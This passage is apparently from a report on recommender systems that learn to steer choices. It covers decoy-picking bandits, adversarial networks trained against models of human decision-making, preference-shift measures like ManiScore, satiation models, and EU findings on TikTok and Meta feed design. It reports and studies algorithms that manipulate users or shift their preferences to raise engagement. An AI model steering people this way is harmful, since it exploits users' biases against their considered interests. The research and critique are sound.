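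A platform of this size could also measure effects of its decoys that outside researchers can't. An experiment needs about 300,000 users in each group to have a good chance of detecting an increase from 2% to 2.1% in the share who choose a target. That is roughly 14 times as many users as in the whole flight experiment, but a large shop could reach that number within days.

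## Systems that learn to steer choices without being told about biases

Software that only counts clicks or sales can come to exploit a bias that none of its designers had in mind. To do so, it needs some control over what people see and a record of what they do next. The Adobe researchers, by contrast, expected engineers to model biases explicitly before a recommender could use them.

### A learner that picks the neighbours

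Suppose the booking site always lists flights A and B and lets a bandit algorithm choose a third. The site earns 10 euros when a traveller buys B and 4 euros when she buys any other flight (both figures are invented). The algorithm can add D, the decoy for B; E, which is slightly worse than A on both price and duration; or F, which is very cheap and very slow.

| Third flight | Buy A | Buy B | Buy the third | Commission per 100 travellers |
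|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (170 euros, 6.5 hours) | 48 | 50 | 2 | 700 euros |
| E (110 euros, 10.5 hours) | 68 | 30 | 2 | 580 euros |
| F (90 euros, 16 hours) | 57 | 38 | 5 | 628 euros |

At first the algorithm tries all three lists. Once 1,000 travellers have seen each list, the gap between D and F, 72 cents per traveller, is more than five times its standard error, and the algorithm soon shows D to almost everyone. It has stored an average and a count for each list, but nothing about prices or durations.

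A larger model that uses prices and durations could learn that showing a flight slightly worse than a high-commission one raises earnings. It could then pick decoys on routes for which it has no sales records.

The algorithm would drop D just as readily if D put travellers off, as decoys did in the personalised film lists. It would take longer to find weaker effects.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

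Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether software could find weaknesses in human choice without a list of biases to start from. They worked in three steps:

1. They recorded people doing a simple task and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next action from what had happened so far.
2. They froze this network and trained a second program, the adversary, against it. The adversary controlled the rewards or what appeared on the screen, and reinforcement learning favoured whatever moved the network's predicted actions towards a goal that the researchers had set.
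3. They ran the trained adversary on new people.

The second step makes the method practical, because the adversary needs far more practice than human volunteers could provide.

| Task | People used to train the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Pressing a key for common shapes but not rare ones | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
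| Trust game, adversary trained to earn the most | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a partner who played at random |
| Trust game, adversary trained to equalise earnings | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with a random partner |

In the first task, each person chose between a left and a right square 100 times and earned a cent whenever the chosen square carried a reward. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it could influence people only through their timing.

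Timing matters because people learn from what they find. Dezfouli and colleagues first tried the method on simulated players that used Q-learning, a standard rule for learning from rewards. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each option pays, usually picks the option with the higher estimate, and updates the estimate after each choice:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

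If α is 0.3 and both estimates start at 0.5, two rewards on the left square raise its estimate to 0.755, and two failures on the right square lower its estimate to 0.245. The player then rarely picks the right square, and so rarely discovers that it has started to give rewards. The adversary got simulated Q-learners to choose the target 73% of the time.

Against people, the adversary rewarded the target several times in a row at the start and only occasionally afterwards. It placed the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square. For example, someone who tried the other square and found nothing often went back to the target on the next turn, so the adversary placed one of the other square's rewards there. These tactics depended on how people learn. An adversary trained on Q-learners got the model of human players to choose the target only 58% of the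 time.

In the second task, the adversary had no information about the person. It set only the order of the shapes, and it placed more of the rare ones late in the session, when people in the training data had made more mistakes. The third task was a game of ten rounds in which a person could invest up to 20 units, the experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One adversary maximised its earnings by paying back generously at first, then less, and nothing in the last round. Another, trained with the same method, made the outcome fairer.

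All three tasks differ greatly from shopping. The stakes were a few cents, participants couldn't switch to a competitor, and the squares had no qualities apart from the payments the adversary arranged. A shop can't decide whether a product will work after a customer has chosen it. The first task is more like a mobile game or a video feed, where the company controls when the next prize or good clip arrives. The second is closer to a recommender's ordinary work, because the adversary changed only the order of items, but the extra errors in that task were mistaken or missed key presses. None of the tasks tested a decoy, and Dezfouli and colleagues leave to later research how their adversaries' tactics relate to the familiar cognitive biases.

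The method also depends on the model of people staying accurate in situations that the adversary creates and that do not appear in the training data. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly for this reason. A platform would have to model choices among far more options, but it would also have far more data and could retrain the model on the results of each attempt.

### Formulas against intuition

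The task with two squares comes from a contest in which Dan and Loewenstein (2019), *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to submit schedules of rewards that would make people favour one of two options as strongly as possible. The contest was meant to test whether quantitative models of behaviour steer choices better than general psychological principles do. Every entry had to place 25 rewards on each option over 100 turns. In one track the schedule was fixed in advance, and in the other a program could react to each person's choices.

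Before the contest, Dan and Loewenstein ran simulations in which every player was a Q-learner. The intuitive schedule put all the rewards for the target at the beginning and all the rewards for the other option at the end, on the principle that first impressions count.

| Schedule | Share of choices for the target |
|---|---|
| Intuitive | 55% |
| Fixed, optimised for Q-learners | 64% |
| Fixed, optimised for a different model, CATIE | 53% |
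| Reactive, optimised for Q-learners | 70% |
| Reactive, optimised for CATIE | 52% |

An accurate model did much better than intuition, and a wrong model did slightly worse. The contest therefore tested which model, if any, was accurate enough for real people.

More than 3,000 people took part. According to Technion UK (2025), which supports the Technion in Israel, the most effective schedule relied on CATIE, a model that Ori Plonsky designed with the Technion's Ido Erev. CATIE stands for "Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration", the four tendencies it combines. The CATIE schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

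A second account of the contest favours intuition. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their own entry to the reactive track, which they based on a hunch that people like regularity rather than on a quantitative model. Their program rewarded every second choice of the target, later every third, then every fourth and every fifth. If a person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they chose the target again. The 262 people who faced this program chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than with any other entry, fixed or reactive. The two accounts are compatible if Technion UK's covers only the fixed schedules, which the organisers had planned to judge separately.

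The people who faced the winning program collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have got by clicking at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly between the two options collected 28, and the rest collected 24.6.

The contest offers mixed support for the Adobe proposal. CATIE's success suggests that an explicit model of people's tendencies can be worth building if it is right. But a neural network with no named biases and a program based on a hunch each reached about 70% in the same task, though with different participants. A company that promised never to model its customers' biases could therefore still exploit them. An explicit model is at least easier to audit. An auditor could look up how much weight CATIE gives to inertia, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues had to run simulations to work out what their adversary was doing.

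### Knowing tastes or moving them

A new algorithm may get more clicks because it predicts users' tastes better or because it changes what they choose. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a test framework called Mirror to distinguish these cases. Before any recommendations, Mirror shows each simulated user every item by itself and records the probability of a click. The items with the highest probabilities are that user's favourites. It then trains an algorithm on past clicks, lets it make recommendations to the same users, and measures the click rate and the share of clicks that go to favourites. If clicks rise while the favourites' share falls, Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to manipulation. They don't consider intent, because users suffer the same harm with or without it.

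One simulation includes a decoy. A traveller compares travel options by time and price, both on a scale where lower is better. Each option's regret is the sum of how much slower and more expensive it is than each of the others, and options with less regret get more clicks.

| Option | Time | Price | Click probability alone | Regret in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.7 |
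| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 52% | 1.0 |

Option 3 is the favourite, but option 2 is a decoy that gives option 1 the least regret when all three are on the list. Travellers always notice the option listed first, and notice the second 80% of the time and the third 60%. If these chances are independent, the order 3, 1, 2 gets clicks from 73 of 100 travellers, 34 of them on the favourite. The order 1, 2, 3 gets clicks from 75, but only 16 on the favourite. An algorithm rewarded for clicks will therefore select the second order.

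Zhu and colleagues trained two kinds of algorithm on lists like these. DeepFM scores each item separately, while SetRank takes the whole list into account. When all the training lists came from a strategy that exploited the decoy, SetRank got more clicks than DeepFM, and a smaller share of its clicks went to favourites.

For a more realistic test, they used simulated users fitted to real clicks on 35,000 search queries, and let the algorithms order five results at a time. ManiScore, their measure of manipulation, compares each list with the same items ordered by the user's initial preferences:

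ManiScore = exp( max[(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0] + max[(C − C₀)/(C + C₀), 0] )

C is the click rate and F the favourites' share for a given list, and C₀ and F₀ are the same figures for the comparison list. A score of 1 means no manipulation. Half of the training data came from the order based on initial preferences, and half from a "greedy" strategy that tried every order on the simulated user and kept the one with the most clicks.

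| Method | Click rate | Clicks on favourites | ManiScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order by initial preferences | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1 |
| DeepFM | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.15 |
| SetRank | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| Greedy | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

Per 1,000 results shown, the greedy strategy got about 36 more clicks in total than the order by initial preferences, but about 37 fewer on favourites. Clicks on results that users had not favoured therefore more than accounted for its gain. The same is true of SetRank's lead over DeepFM, which was only about two clicks per 1,000 results. Zhu and colleagues examined one pair of results and found that putting a middling one before the favourite made both seem more relevant, a contrast effect that no one had programmed.

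However, ManiScore has a flaw. Because it adds the two terms, a list that puts favourites too low and gets fewer clicks as a result still scores above 1, even though it is a poor list rather than a manipulative one. This may explain why LambdaFM, which scores each item separately and gained almost no clicks over DeepFM, has a higher score than SetRank.

The training data often mattered more than the algorithm. As the greedy strategy supplied more of the data, all three algorithms got more clicks, but fewer of those clicks went to favourites. If a company replaced a manipulative recommender and trained the new one on the old one's logs, the new one could therefore learn much of the same behaviour.

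Two further simulations followed users over several rounds. They also measured preference shift, which is 0 if a user's ranking of favourites is the same at the end as at the start, and 1 if it has changed completely.

| Simulation and method | Click rate | Clicks on favourites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics: initial preferences | 36.3% | 66.9% | 0.002 |
| Topics: network without click history | 37.3% | 52.8% | 0.007 |
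| Topics: network with recent clicks | 38.3% | 32.0% | 0.014 |
| Topics: planning ahead | 38.6% | 28.0% | 0.020 |
| Games: initial preferences | 43.8% | 100.0% | 0.650 |
| Games: network without recent clicks | 46.4% | 69.7% | 0.758 |
| Games: network with recent clicks | 48.6% | 63.7% | 0.766 |
| Games: trained to maximise clicks | 55.2% | 56.8% | 0.774 |

In the topics simulation, the planning strategy got fewer clicks than the first method for nine rounds and more from the tenth, because it moved users towards topics that kept them on the platform longer. In the second simulation, with users fitted to logs from games by the company NetEase, algorithms that used recent clicks again got more clicks overall but fewer on favourites. Yet preferences shifted by 0.65 even when the recommender followed initial preferences, so steering does not explain most of the measured shift. Zhu and colleagues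 conclude that real users "can be manipulated" in this way, but they tested this on models of real people, so any mistakes in those models also affect the results.

### Penalising induced preference shifts

Zhu and colleagues measure a recommender's influence after training it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting that influence before deployment and training the recommender to keep it within limits. They are mainly concerned with systems that maximise long-term engagement. Such a system has an incentive to shift people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, for example because more content matches them.

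*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) had already shown in simulation that this can happen. An ordinary Q-learning recommender learned to make recommendations that changed its simulated users' content preferences, though the simulation was much smaller than a real platform.

Carroll and colleagues first train a neural network on logs of what users saw and chose. The network uses a user's history to estimate her current preferences and predict her next choice. To test a new recommender, they have it select the next list, use the network to predict what the user would choose from it, add that choice to her history, and repeat. This forecasts how her preferences would develop under the new recommender.

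Next they need a standard for which changes are acceptable. They don't try to define good changes, and instead name a few "safe shifts" that they trust and treat large departures from them as suspect. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if the user saw random recommendations, which they call the natural preference shift. The distance from a safe shift is:

distance = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

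Here xₜ is the item the user picks at time t, uₜ represents her preferences under the recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ represents the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. Suppose she used to value each article about political quarrels at 0.3, now values each at 0.8, and reads ten of them. The articles are worth 8 by her current preferences, which is all an ordinary engagement measure would record, and 3 by her initial ones, so the distance from her initial preferences is 8 − 3 = 5. If an election would have raised her valuation to 0.4 even with random recommendations, the distance from the natural shift is 8 − 4 = 4.

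In one experiment, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. Even a recommender that considered only the next choice did this, though to a lesser degree. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender penalised for unsafe preference shifts. The penalised recommender still generated engagement. The trained network predicted preferences almost as well as a method given the true rules for how they changed.

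Those rules came from an existing model of preference change, which the researchers used to create the users. With real people, nobody could check the estimated preferences against the true ones. The method also assumes a known relation between what people prefer and what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone can't establish this kind of assumption. The network also has to predict reactions to a recommender that nobody has used yet. Carroll and colleagues hope that logs from many different recommenders will make this possible.

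The results also depend on which shifts are chosen as safe. For example, random recommendations aren't neutral if most of the catalogue is about political quarrels. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the penalty will sometimes restrict a harmless recommender. A company could also use the same trained network to find the most profitable way to change people, much as Dezfouli and colleagues used theirs.

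### Learning, persuasion or manipulation

People's choices also change because they learn things. Someone may come to love string quartets after a service recommends the first one she hears. If she then listens more, the service has changed her preferences and gained from it, which is enough to meet Zhu and colleagues' definition of manipulation. In their topics simulation, the planning strategy gained clicks partly by moving users to topics with better documents, and this counted against it under Mirror.

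The objection is sound, but people can learn and be manipulated at the same time. In the contest, people who kept choosing the target were drawing a reasonable conclusion, because it had given them more reward per choice than the other option. The program had arranged for them to miss most of the other option's rewards, so they learned something false from accurate feedback. One therefore has to ask whether what people learned is true, and whether they would still choose the same way if they knew how the platform had selected what they saw.

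Three tests would help to tell these cases apart.

| Test | True information | Skewed selection | Contrast effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the items singly some weeks later | Choice stays changed | Choice stays changed | Choice returns to what it was |
| Give other people all the facts without recommendations | They choose the same way | They choose differently | They choose differently |
| Explain how the platform selected the items | Little change | Choice moves back | Uncertain, since some effects survive disclosure |

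Persuasion by good reasons should pass the second and third tests, as true information does. Acquired tastes are harder to judge, because no list of facts can replace hearing the quartet. For these, researchers could ask people beforehand which interests they would like to develop, and ask them again months later whether they are glad of the change. The later answer isn't enough evidence on its own, because changing someone's taste may also change what she thinks of the result. A comparison group given random recommendations would show how much the taste would have changed anyway.

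### Evidence from deployed recommenders

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether a deployed recommender has learned to exploit a choice bias. The closest is *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a large randomised experiment on a live platform. The platform ran a temporary content-moderation campaign meant to do social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, and the recommender learned from that behaviour and changed the mix of content categories in their feeds. The platform became more engaging, even after the campaign had ended.

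The experiment used exposure, conversion rates and differences between users to separate the recommender's adaptation from simple persuasion and the novelty of the campaign. It is good evidence that a deployed recommender can turn a short-lived change in behaviour into a lasting one that nobody planned. But it doesn't show that the extra engagement came from a bias. The recommender may have found interests that users already had, and the study suggests that platforms could use such campaigns to find hidden preferences.

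Outside researchers struggle to run such experiments. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that live studies face restrictive platform policies and short observation periods, while simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues chose simulation partly because live tests can cost the company revenue.

A platform could run a direct test. It would keep the recommended item the same for everyone, let the trained model choose the neighbouring items for half of the users, and choose them at random for the rest. Any difference in sales of the recommended item would come from the neighbours.

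## Novelty: modelling boredom, and the case against TikTok's feed

The Adobe researchers gave no formula for when a recommender should offer something new instead of a user's favourite genre, but others have modelled how much variety people want and how quickly they tire of what they like. A service can use such a model to please its listeners or to keep them listening longer than they want. By November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, had accused TikTok of fuelling the urge to scroll with constant new videos and of showing people too much of the same thing.

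### How much novelty people want

A music service can set aside, say, 30% of its recommendations for songs the listener has never played. In *I Like to Explore Sometimes*, Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues (2015) argue that recommenders with a fixed balance like this largely ignore how much novelty each user needs. They studied music listening and found that the appetite for novelty varies widely between people and in the same person over time. They predicted each listener's appetite from past listening and had the recommender adjust its mix to match.

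Suppose a listener wants 2 new songs out of 20 in an ordinary week and 10 out of 20 when she has tired of her favourites. If the two kinds of week are equally common, a recommender that always makes 30% of its songs new will match her average. But it will give her 6 new songs every week, which is 4 too many in an ordinary week and 4 too few in the other kind.

Past listening is an imperfect guide to someone's appetite for new music. A listener who played ten new songs last week may have been exploring, or may have left an automatic playlist running while she cooked. In the second case, the service would treat its own choices as evidence of her curiosity and offer her more new songs. Tastes can also change for reasons that listening logs don't record, such as a new job or the end of a relationship.

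### A schedule that allows for boredom

Kapoor and colleagues' approach predicts how much novelty to offer, but not when a favourite is worth playing again. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi and colleagues, 2020) describes a bandit problem in which an option pays less each time the algorithm repeats it and recovers when the algorithm leaves it alone. Each genre has a satiation level s, which starts at zero. Without the random noise that the full model includes, the equations are:

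s(t) = γ × (s(t − 1) + u(t − 1))

enjoyment(t) = b − λ × s(t)

Here u is 1 if the service played the genre on the previous occasion and 0 otherwise, and b is how much the listener enjoys the genre when it is fresh. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of satiation that carries over from one occasion to the next, and λ is how strongly satiation reduces enjoyment.

For example, a listener might rate fresh jazz at 8 and fresh folk at 5.5, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 4 for both genres. After one evening of jazz, her satiation is 0.5 and a second evening is worth 6. After two evenings, it is 0.75 and a third is worth 5. The table shows six evenings under three systems, with J for jazz and F for folk.

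| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ignores satiation | J 8.0 | J 6.0 | J 5.0 | J 4.5 | J 4.3 | J 4.1 | 31.9 |
| Greedy, tracks satiation | J 8.0 | J 6.0 | F 5.5 | J 6.5 | J 5.3 | F 5.0 | 36.3 |
| Plans ahead | J 8.0 | F 5.5 | J 7.0 | J 5.5 | F 5.0 | J 6.4 | 37.4 |

A greedy system plays whichever genre has the highest score now. With fixed scores, it plays jazz every evening. If it tracks satiation, it rotates, but only once jazz has become less enjoyable than folk. The planner switches an evening earlier. On the second evening it plays folk, worth 5.5, instead of jazz, worth 6, because skipping jazz for one evening makes it worth 7 on the third evening instead of 5. No other order of the two genres gives a higher total over the six evenings.

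About four fifths of the improvement comes from accounting for satiation, and the rest from planning. Leqi and colleagues show that planning adds nothing if every option has the same parameters and there is no noise. The greedy choice is then optimal, because the most enjoyable genre is the one the user is least tired of.

A real service would have to learn the parameters. Leqi and colleagues propose a method called Explore-Estimate-Plan, which first plays options repeatedly to see how the reward falls, then estimates the parameters and plans a schedule. The repeated plays have to bore listeners a little to provide the data for these estimates. The model also gives each genre its own satiation level, so it assumes that an evening of swing doesn't reduce the appetite for bebop, which few jazz listeners would find realistic.

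The choice of reward matters more. The same equations give the schedule the listener will enjoy most over the week if the reward is her own ratings, but the schedule that keeps her listening longest if the reward is minutes of listening. The two schedules may be the same, but the equations don't guarantee it.

### Early interest can mislead a trial

Companies usually test a version with more novelty on a random group of users for a week or two before deciding whether to adopt it. People often try a new feature because it is new, and the test can end before their interest fades.

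Suppose users of the existing service listen for 60 minutes a day. Users given a new "discover" page listen 6 minutes more in the first week, 2.5 more in the second and 0.75 more in the third, but eventually 1 minute less, because the page has pushed their own playlists down the screen. After two weeks the average gain is 4.25 minutes, or about 7%, so the company introduces a page that reduces listening in the long run.

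The company could check for this by plotting the gain against the time since each person first saw the page. It could also look separately at new users, because the old version would have been equally new to them. The surest check is to keep a random group on the old version for several months.

Short trials can also underrate novelty. Most unfamiliar songs disappoint, so a listener who gets more of them may listen less this week, but the one song in twenty that she loves may lead her to an artist she plays for years. If the same model serves both groups in a trial, what it learns from trying songs on one group also improves its recommendations to the other. The company would then see little difference between the groups even if the exploration had helped both.

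### More engagement, less benefit

A trial long enough to avoid these errors would still measure only what people do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. People in this model have inconsistent preferences: they can continue to the next item on impulse, but they judge on reflection whether their time on the platform is worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues show that such people may spend long sessions on a platform and gain very little from them.

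In a simplified example with invented numbers, a woman watches short clips after work. On reflection, she values the first 10 clips of an evening at 2 each and later ones at nothing, and she values the time each clip takes at 0.5, since she could spend it on something else. Once she opens the app, she watches until the impulse fades, but she opens it only if she expects the evening's viewing to be worth the time.

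| Version of the app | Clips per evening | Clips of value to her | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Clips start automatically | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| More gripping clips | 39 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Even more gripping clips | 45 if she opened it | 10 | −2.5, so she deletes it |
| Better clips than the original | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The company sees only the number of clips she watches. Over the first three versions, this measure of engagement rises from 10 to 20 to 39, which the company takes as progress, while her benefit falls almost to zero. With the fourth version she quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

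The second and last versions both double the number of clips, but one reduces her benefit by a third and the other doubles it. Kleinberg and colleagues find that whether greater engagement is good for users depends on the direction in which the platform changes its content. A company therefore can't tell from a rise in viewing whether it has helped or harmed its users.

This weakens the argument that customers won't keep coming back to a company that serves them badly. She would have kept coming back for a benefit of 0.5. The company would see her leave only once using the app had become worse for her than not using it, so it could raise engagement until just before that point and leave her with almost no benefit.

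The model assumes that a user's considered judgement is the one that counts. This is easy to accept when she means to be asleep by eleven and is still watching at one, but less obvious when she thinks she ought to prefer documentaries, enjoys clips of cooking disasters and feels slightly ashamed afterwards.

### The February findings on TikTok

TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, shows people a continuous stream of short videos selected by a recommender. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks from their design, including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing. They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. A platform can therefore break the law by assessing a risk carelessly or doing too little about it, and the European Commission doesn't have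 to show that the app made a particular person ill.

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed in both duties. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. The Commission argues that TikTok constantly "rewards" people with new content, which fuels the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". It says this may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control.

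On the first duty, the Commission found that TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These are better indicators than total viewing time, because a teenager watching at two in the morning on a school night is less likely to approve of it on reflection. They don't prove compulsive use, since someone may open an app forty times a day to answer friends.

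On the second duty, the Commission judged that TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss and that parental controls demand time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to change the basic design of the service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, adapting the recommender, and introducing effective breaks, including at night. In the example above, a break would give the woman another chance to consider whether to keep watching after her tenth clip, whereas she could swipe away a message on the same impulse that made her watch on.

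*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. The Commission says it based them on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, the company's answers to its questions, a review of the research, and interviews with experts, including some in behavioural addiction. But EUfactcheck's *Mostly true* points out that the Commission published a press release and not the findings. Outsiders therefore can't check how far the conclusions rest on TikTok's own data and how far on studies of other products.

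### Facebook and Instagram

On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, citing the same four features. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*, the Commission also found that Meta had not considered how optimising formats such as Reels (short videos) and Stories (temporary posts) could lead to excessive use. Meta turns on time-management tools for teenagers by default, but the Commission thinks teenagers can dismiss these too easily as well. It also gave little weight to the tips and links to mental health resources that Meta keeps on a separate "safety centre" page.

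The Commission's suggestions for Meta go slightly further than those for TikTok. Erkul Dayanç (2026) reports in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* that they include disabling autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making the recommenders rely less on engagement. Meta has the right to examine the Commission's file and respond in writing.

The default matters because people tend to keep it. People who want an endless feed can still choose one, which makes the default easier to defend than a ban. A company could undermine it by asking people every time they open the app to turn autoplay back on.

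### New videos on the same subject

The Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 on TikTok's For You feed are almost the opposite of the complaint about constant new content. The Commission believes the feed leads people into "rabbit holes" by recommending more and more of whatever they have engaged with. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* gives the example of someone who repeatedly watches videos about weight loss or body image and gets more of them. The Commission warns that such repeated exposure can increase sadness and anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsen existing eating disorders.

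The two complaints are compatible because every video in such a feed is new, but the subject hardly changes. In the satiation model, a listener tires of a genre and the planner switches to another. A feed might fail to do this because its recommender measures something that doesn't fall as people tire. The Romanian news site Calea Europeană, in *Comisia Europeană constată preliminar că feed-ul „For You” al TikTok încalcă prevederile*, reports the Commission's view that TikTok's system treats watching and liking as signs of interest, even when the content may distress the viewer.

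Suppose a lonely viewer watches each video about loneliness for 40 seconds, however many she has seen, and each football video for 30. If viewing time is the reward, λ is zero for loneliness, and even a system that plans ahead will never show her football. If her own rating is the reward, and loneliness starts at 5 with the same γ and λ as jazz, she rates successive loneliness videos 5, 3, 2 and 1.5. A system that recorded those ratings would soon show her something else.

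TikTok has measures to diversify the feed and a "not interested" button, but the Commission found neither effective enough. The Commission says the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's stated wish to see less of something. In an invented example, loneliness videos score 40 and football videos score 30. If each press of the button cut the loneliness score by a tenth, the first press would lower it to 36, still ahead of football. The user would have to press three times before football ranked higher, and might well conclude after the first press that the button did nothing.

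The Commission suggests that TikTok give more weight to people's explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make the content controls easier to reach and test the algorithm regularly. This would bring the recommender closer to people's considered preferences. But most people rarely press the buttons that express a preference, so a system without viewing time would have much less information about them and might serve them worse. Following explicit preferences isn't always safe either, because someone with an eating disorder may ask for videos about weight loss.

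Adding variety to address the November findings could also worsen the problem raised in February, unless TikTok introduced breaks that people can't simply dismiss. Boredom is one reason people put their phones down. A feed that rotated its subjects skilfully would be less likely to lead anyone down a rabbit hole, but it would also postpone boredom, as the planner did with jazz and folk, and people might scroll for longer.

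*EU yêu cầu TikTok điều chỉnh thuật toán*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, reports that TikTok rejects these findings too. The company says they are inaccurate and misrepresent how the platform works and protects its users, and that it already offers many tools for controlling what people see. This doesn't answer the Commission's objection that the tools do too little. TikTok could answer it with data showing how much a feed changes after someone presses "not interested".

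All three sets of findings, from investigations that began in 2024, were still preliminary in November 2026. According to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, the TikTok investigation has also produced preliminary findings on researchers' access to data in October 2025, binding commitments on advertising transparency that December, and preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July 2026. The company may inspect the file and reply, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, that would be about $11 billion. The Romanian report *TikTok, în vizorul Comisiei Europene pentru afectarea sănătății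 mintale a utilizatorilor* notes that the investigation had led to accusations but no fines by 6 November.

### Unpredictable rewards and compulsive use

The usual explanation of why feeds hold people's attention compares feeds to slot machines. A person who swipes doesn't know whether the next video will be dull or wonderful, and this uncertainty makes her more likely to swipe again. Natasha Schüll, who studies media and culture at New York University, makes this comparison in Euronews' *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *How have platforms addressed addictive design under the DSA* argues that unpredictable rewards activate the dopamine processes involved in anticipation, and that people repeat the action more and more and gradually become less able to stop.

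The evidence is not equally good at each stage of this argument.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The timing of rewards can make people repeat an action | Laboratory experiments |
| A feed delivers its rewards unpredictably | Follows from videos that vary in appeal |
| Unpredictability makes people scroll for longer | Mostly an analogy with gambling |
| Longer scrolling becomes compulsive use | Disputed; recent experiments found no sign of the mechanisms known from drugs |

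The contest with two squares, in which the timing of rewards steered people's choices, belongs in the first row, but none of its participants had trouble stopping. A system can belong in the second row even if nobody intended it to imitate gambling. A recommender that can't perfectly predict what someone will like produces a mixture of hits and misses, in an order that looks random to the viewer.

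The Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, describes the harms more cautiously than the Commission's press releases do. Its *Addictive online design* (2026) appeared on 11 November, five days after the findings on the For You feed. It covers the business model that rewards companies for holding attention, the design features they use and the psychological mechanisms behind them. It presents problematic use as a possible result of these features and harm to wellbeing as a potential risk, and it also covers gaps in the evidence and points of debate. On this reading, companies' incentive to maximise engagement is well established, but the claim that engaging features lead to compulsive use is an inference.

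Estimates of how many people have a problem also vary widely. In November 2026 an expert commission of *The Lancet Psychiatry* estimated that problematic internet use of all kinds may affect more than 10% of people worldwide, as Gajbhiye reports in *Putting down your phone may have less to do with willpower*. One study from the pandemic found 25%, but only 7.9% under stricter criteria. For social media alone the figure is around 5%. The commission reviewed existing research and ran no new experiment. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, personalised recommendations and unpredictable rewards among the features that make it hard to stop, but prevalence estimates can't show which of these features, if any, is responsible. People may also use their phones more because they are lonely or anxious, for reasons designers don't control.

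Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, tested the comparison with drugs more directly. Theories of drug addiction distinguish wanting from liking. As an addiction develops, the person wants the drug more while the pleasure stays the same or fades, and they keep taking it even when the effects have become unpleasant. To look for these patterns, the researchers had participants choose, on each trial, whether to make an effort, adjusted to their ability, in return for time on TikTok. They then used a statistical model to separate the effects of effort and reward size from a general readiness to accept, which they used as their measure of wanting.

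In the first experiment, 95 people worked for access to TikTok in one session and to Netflix in another, a week apart. They showed no greater wanting for TikTok, but the evidence was weak, since the data were only about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. They enjoyed TikTok less. The gap between wanting and liking was therefore wider for TikTok, as the addiction theory predicts, but it came from lower liking rather than higher wanting.

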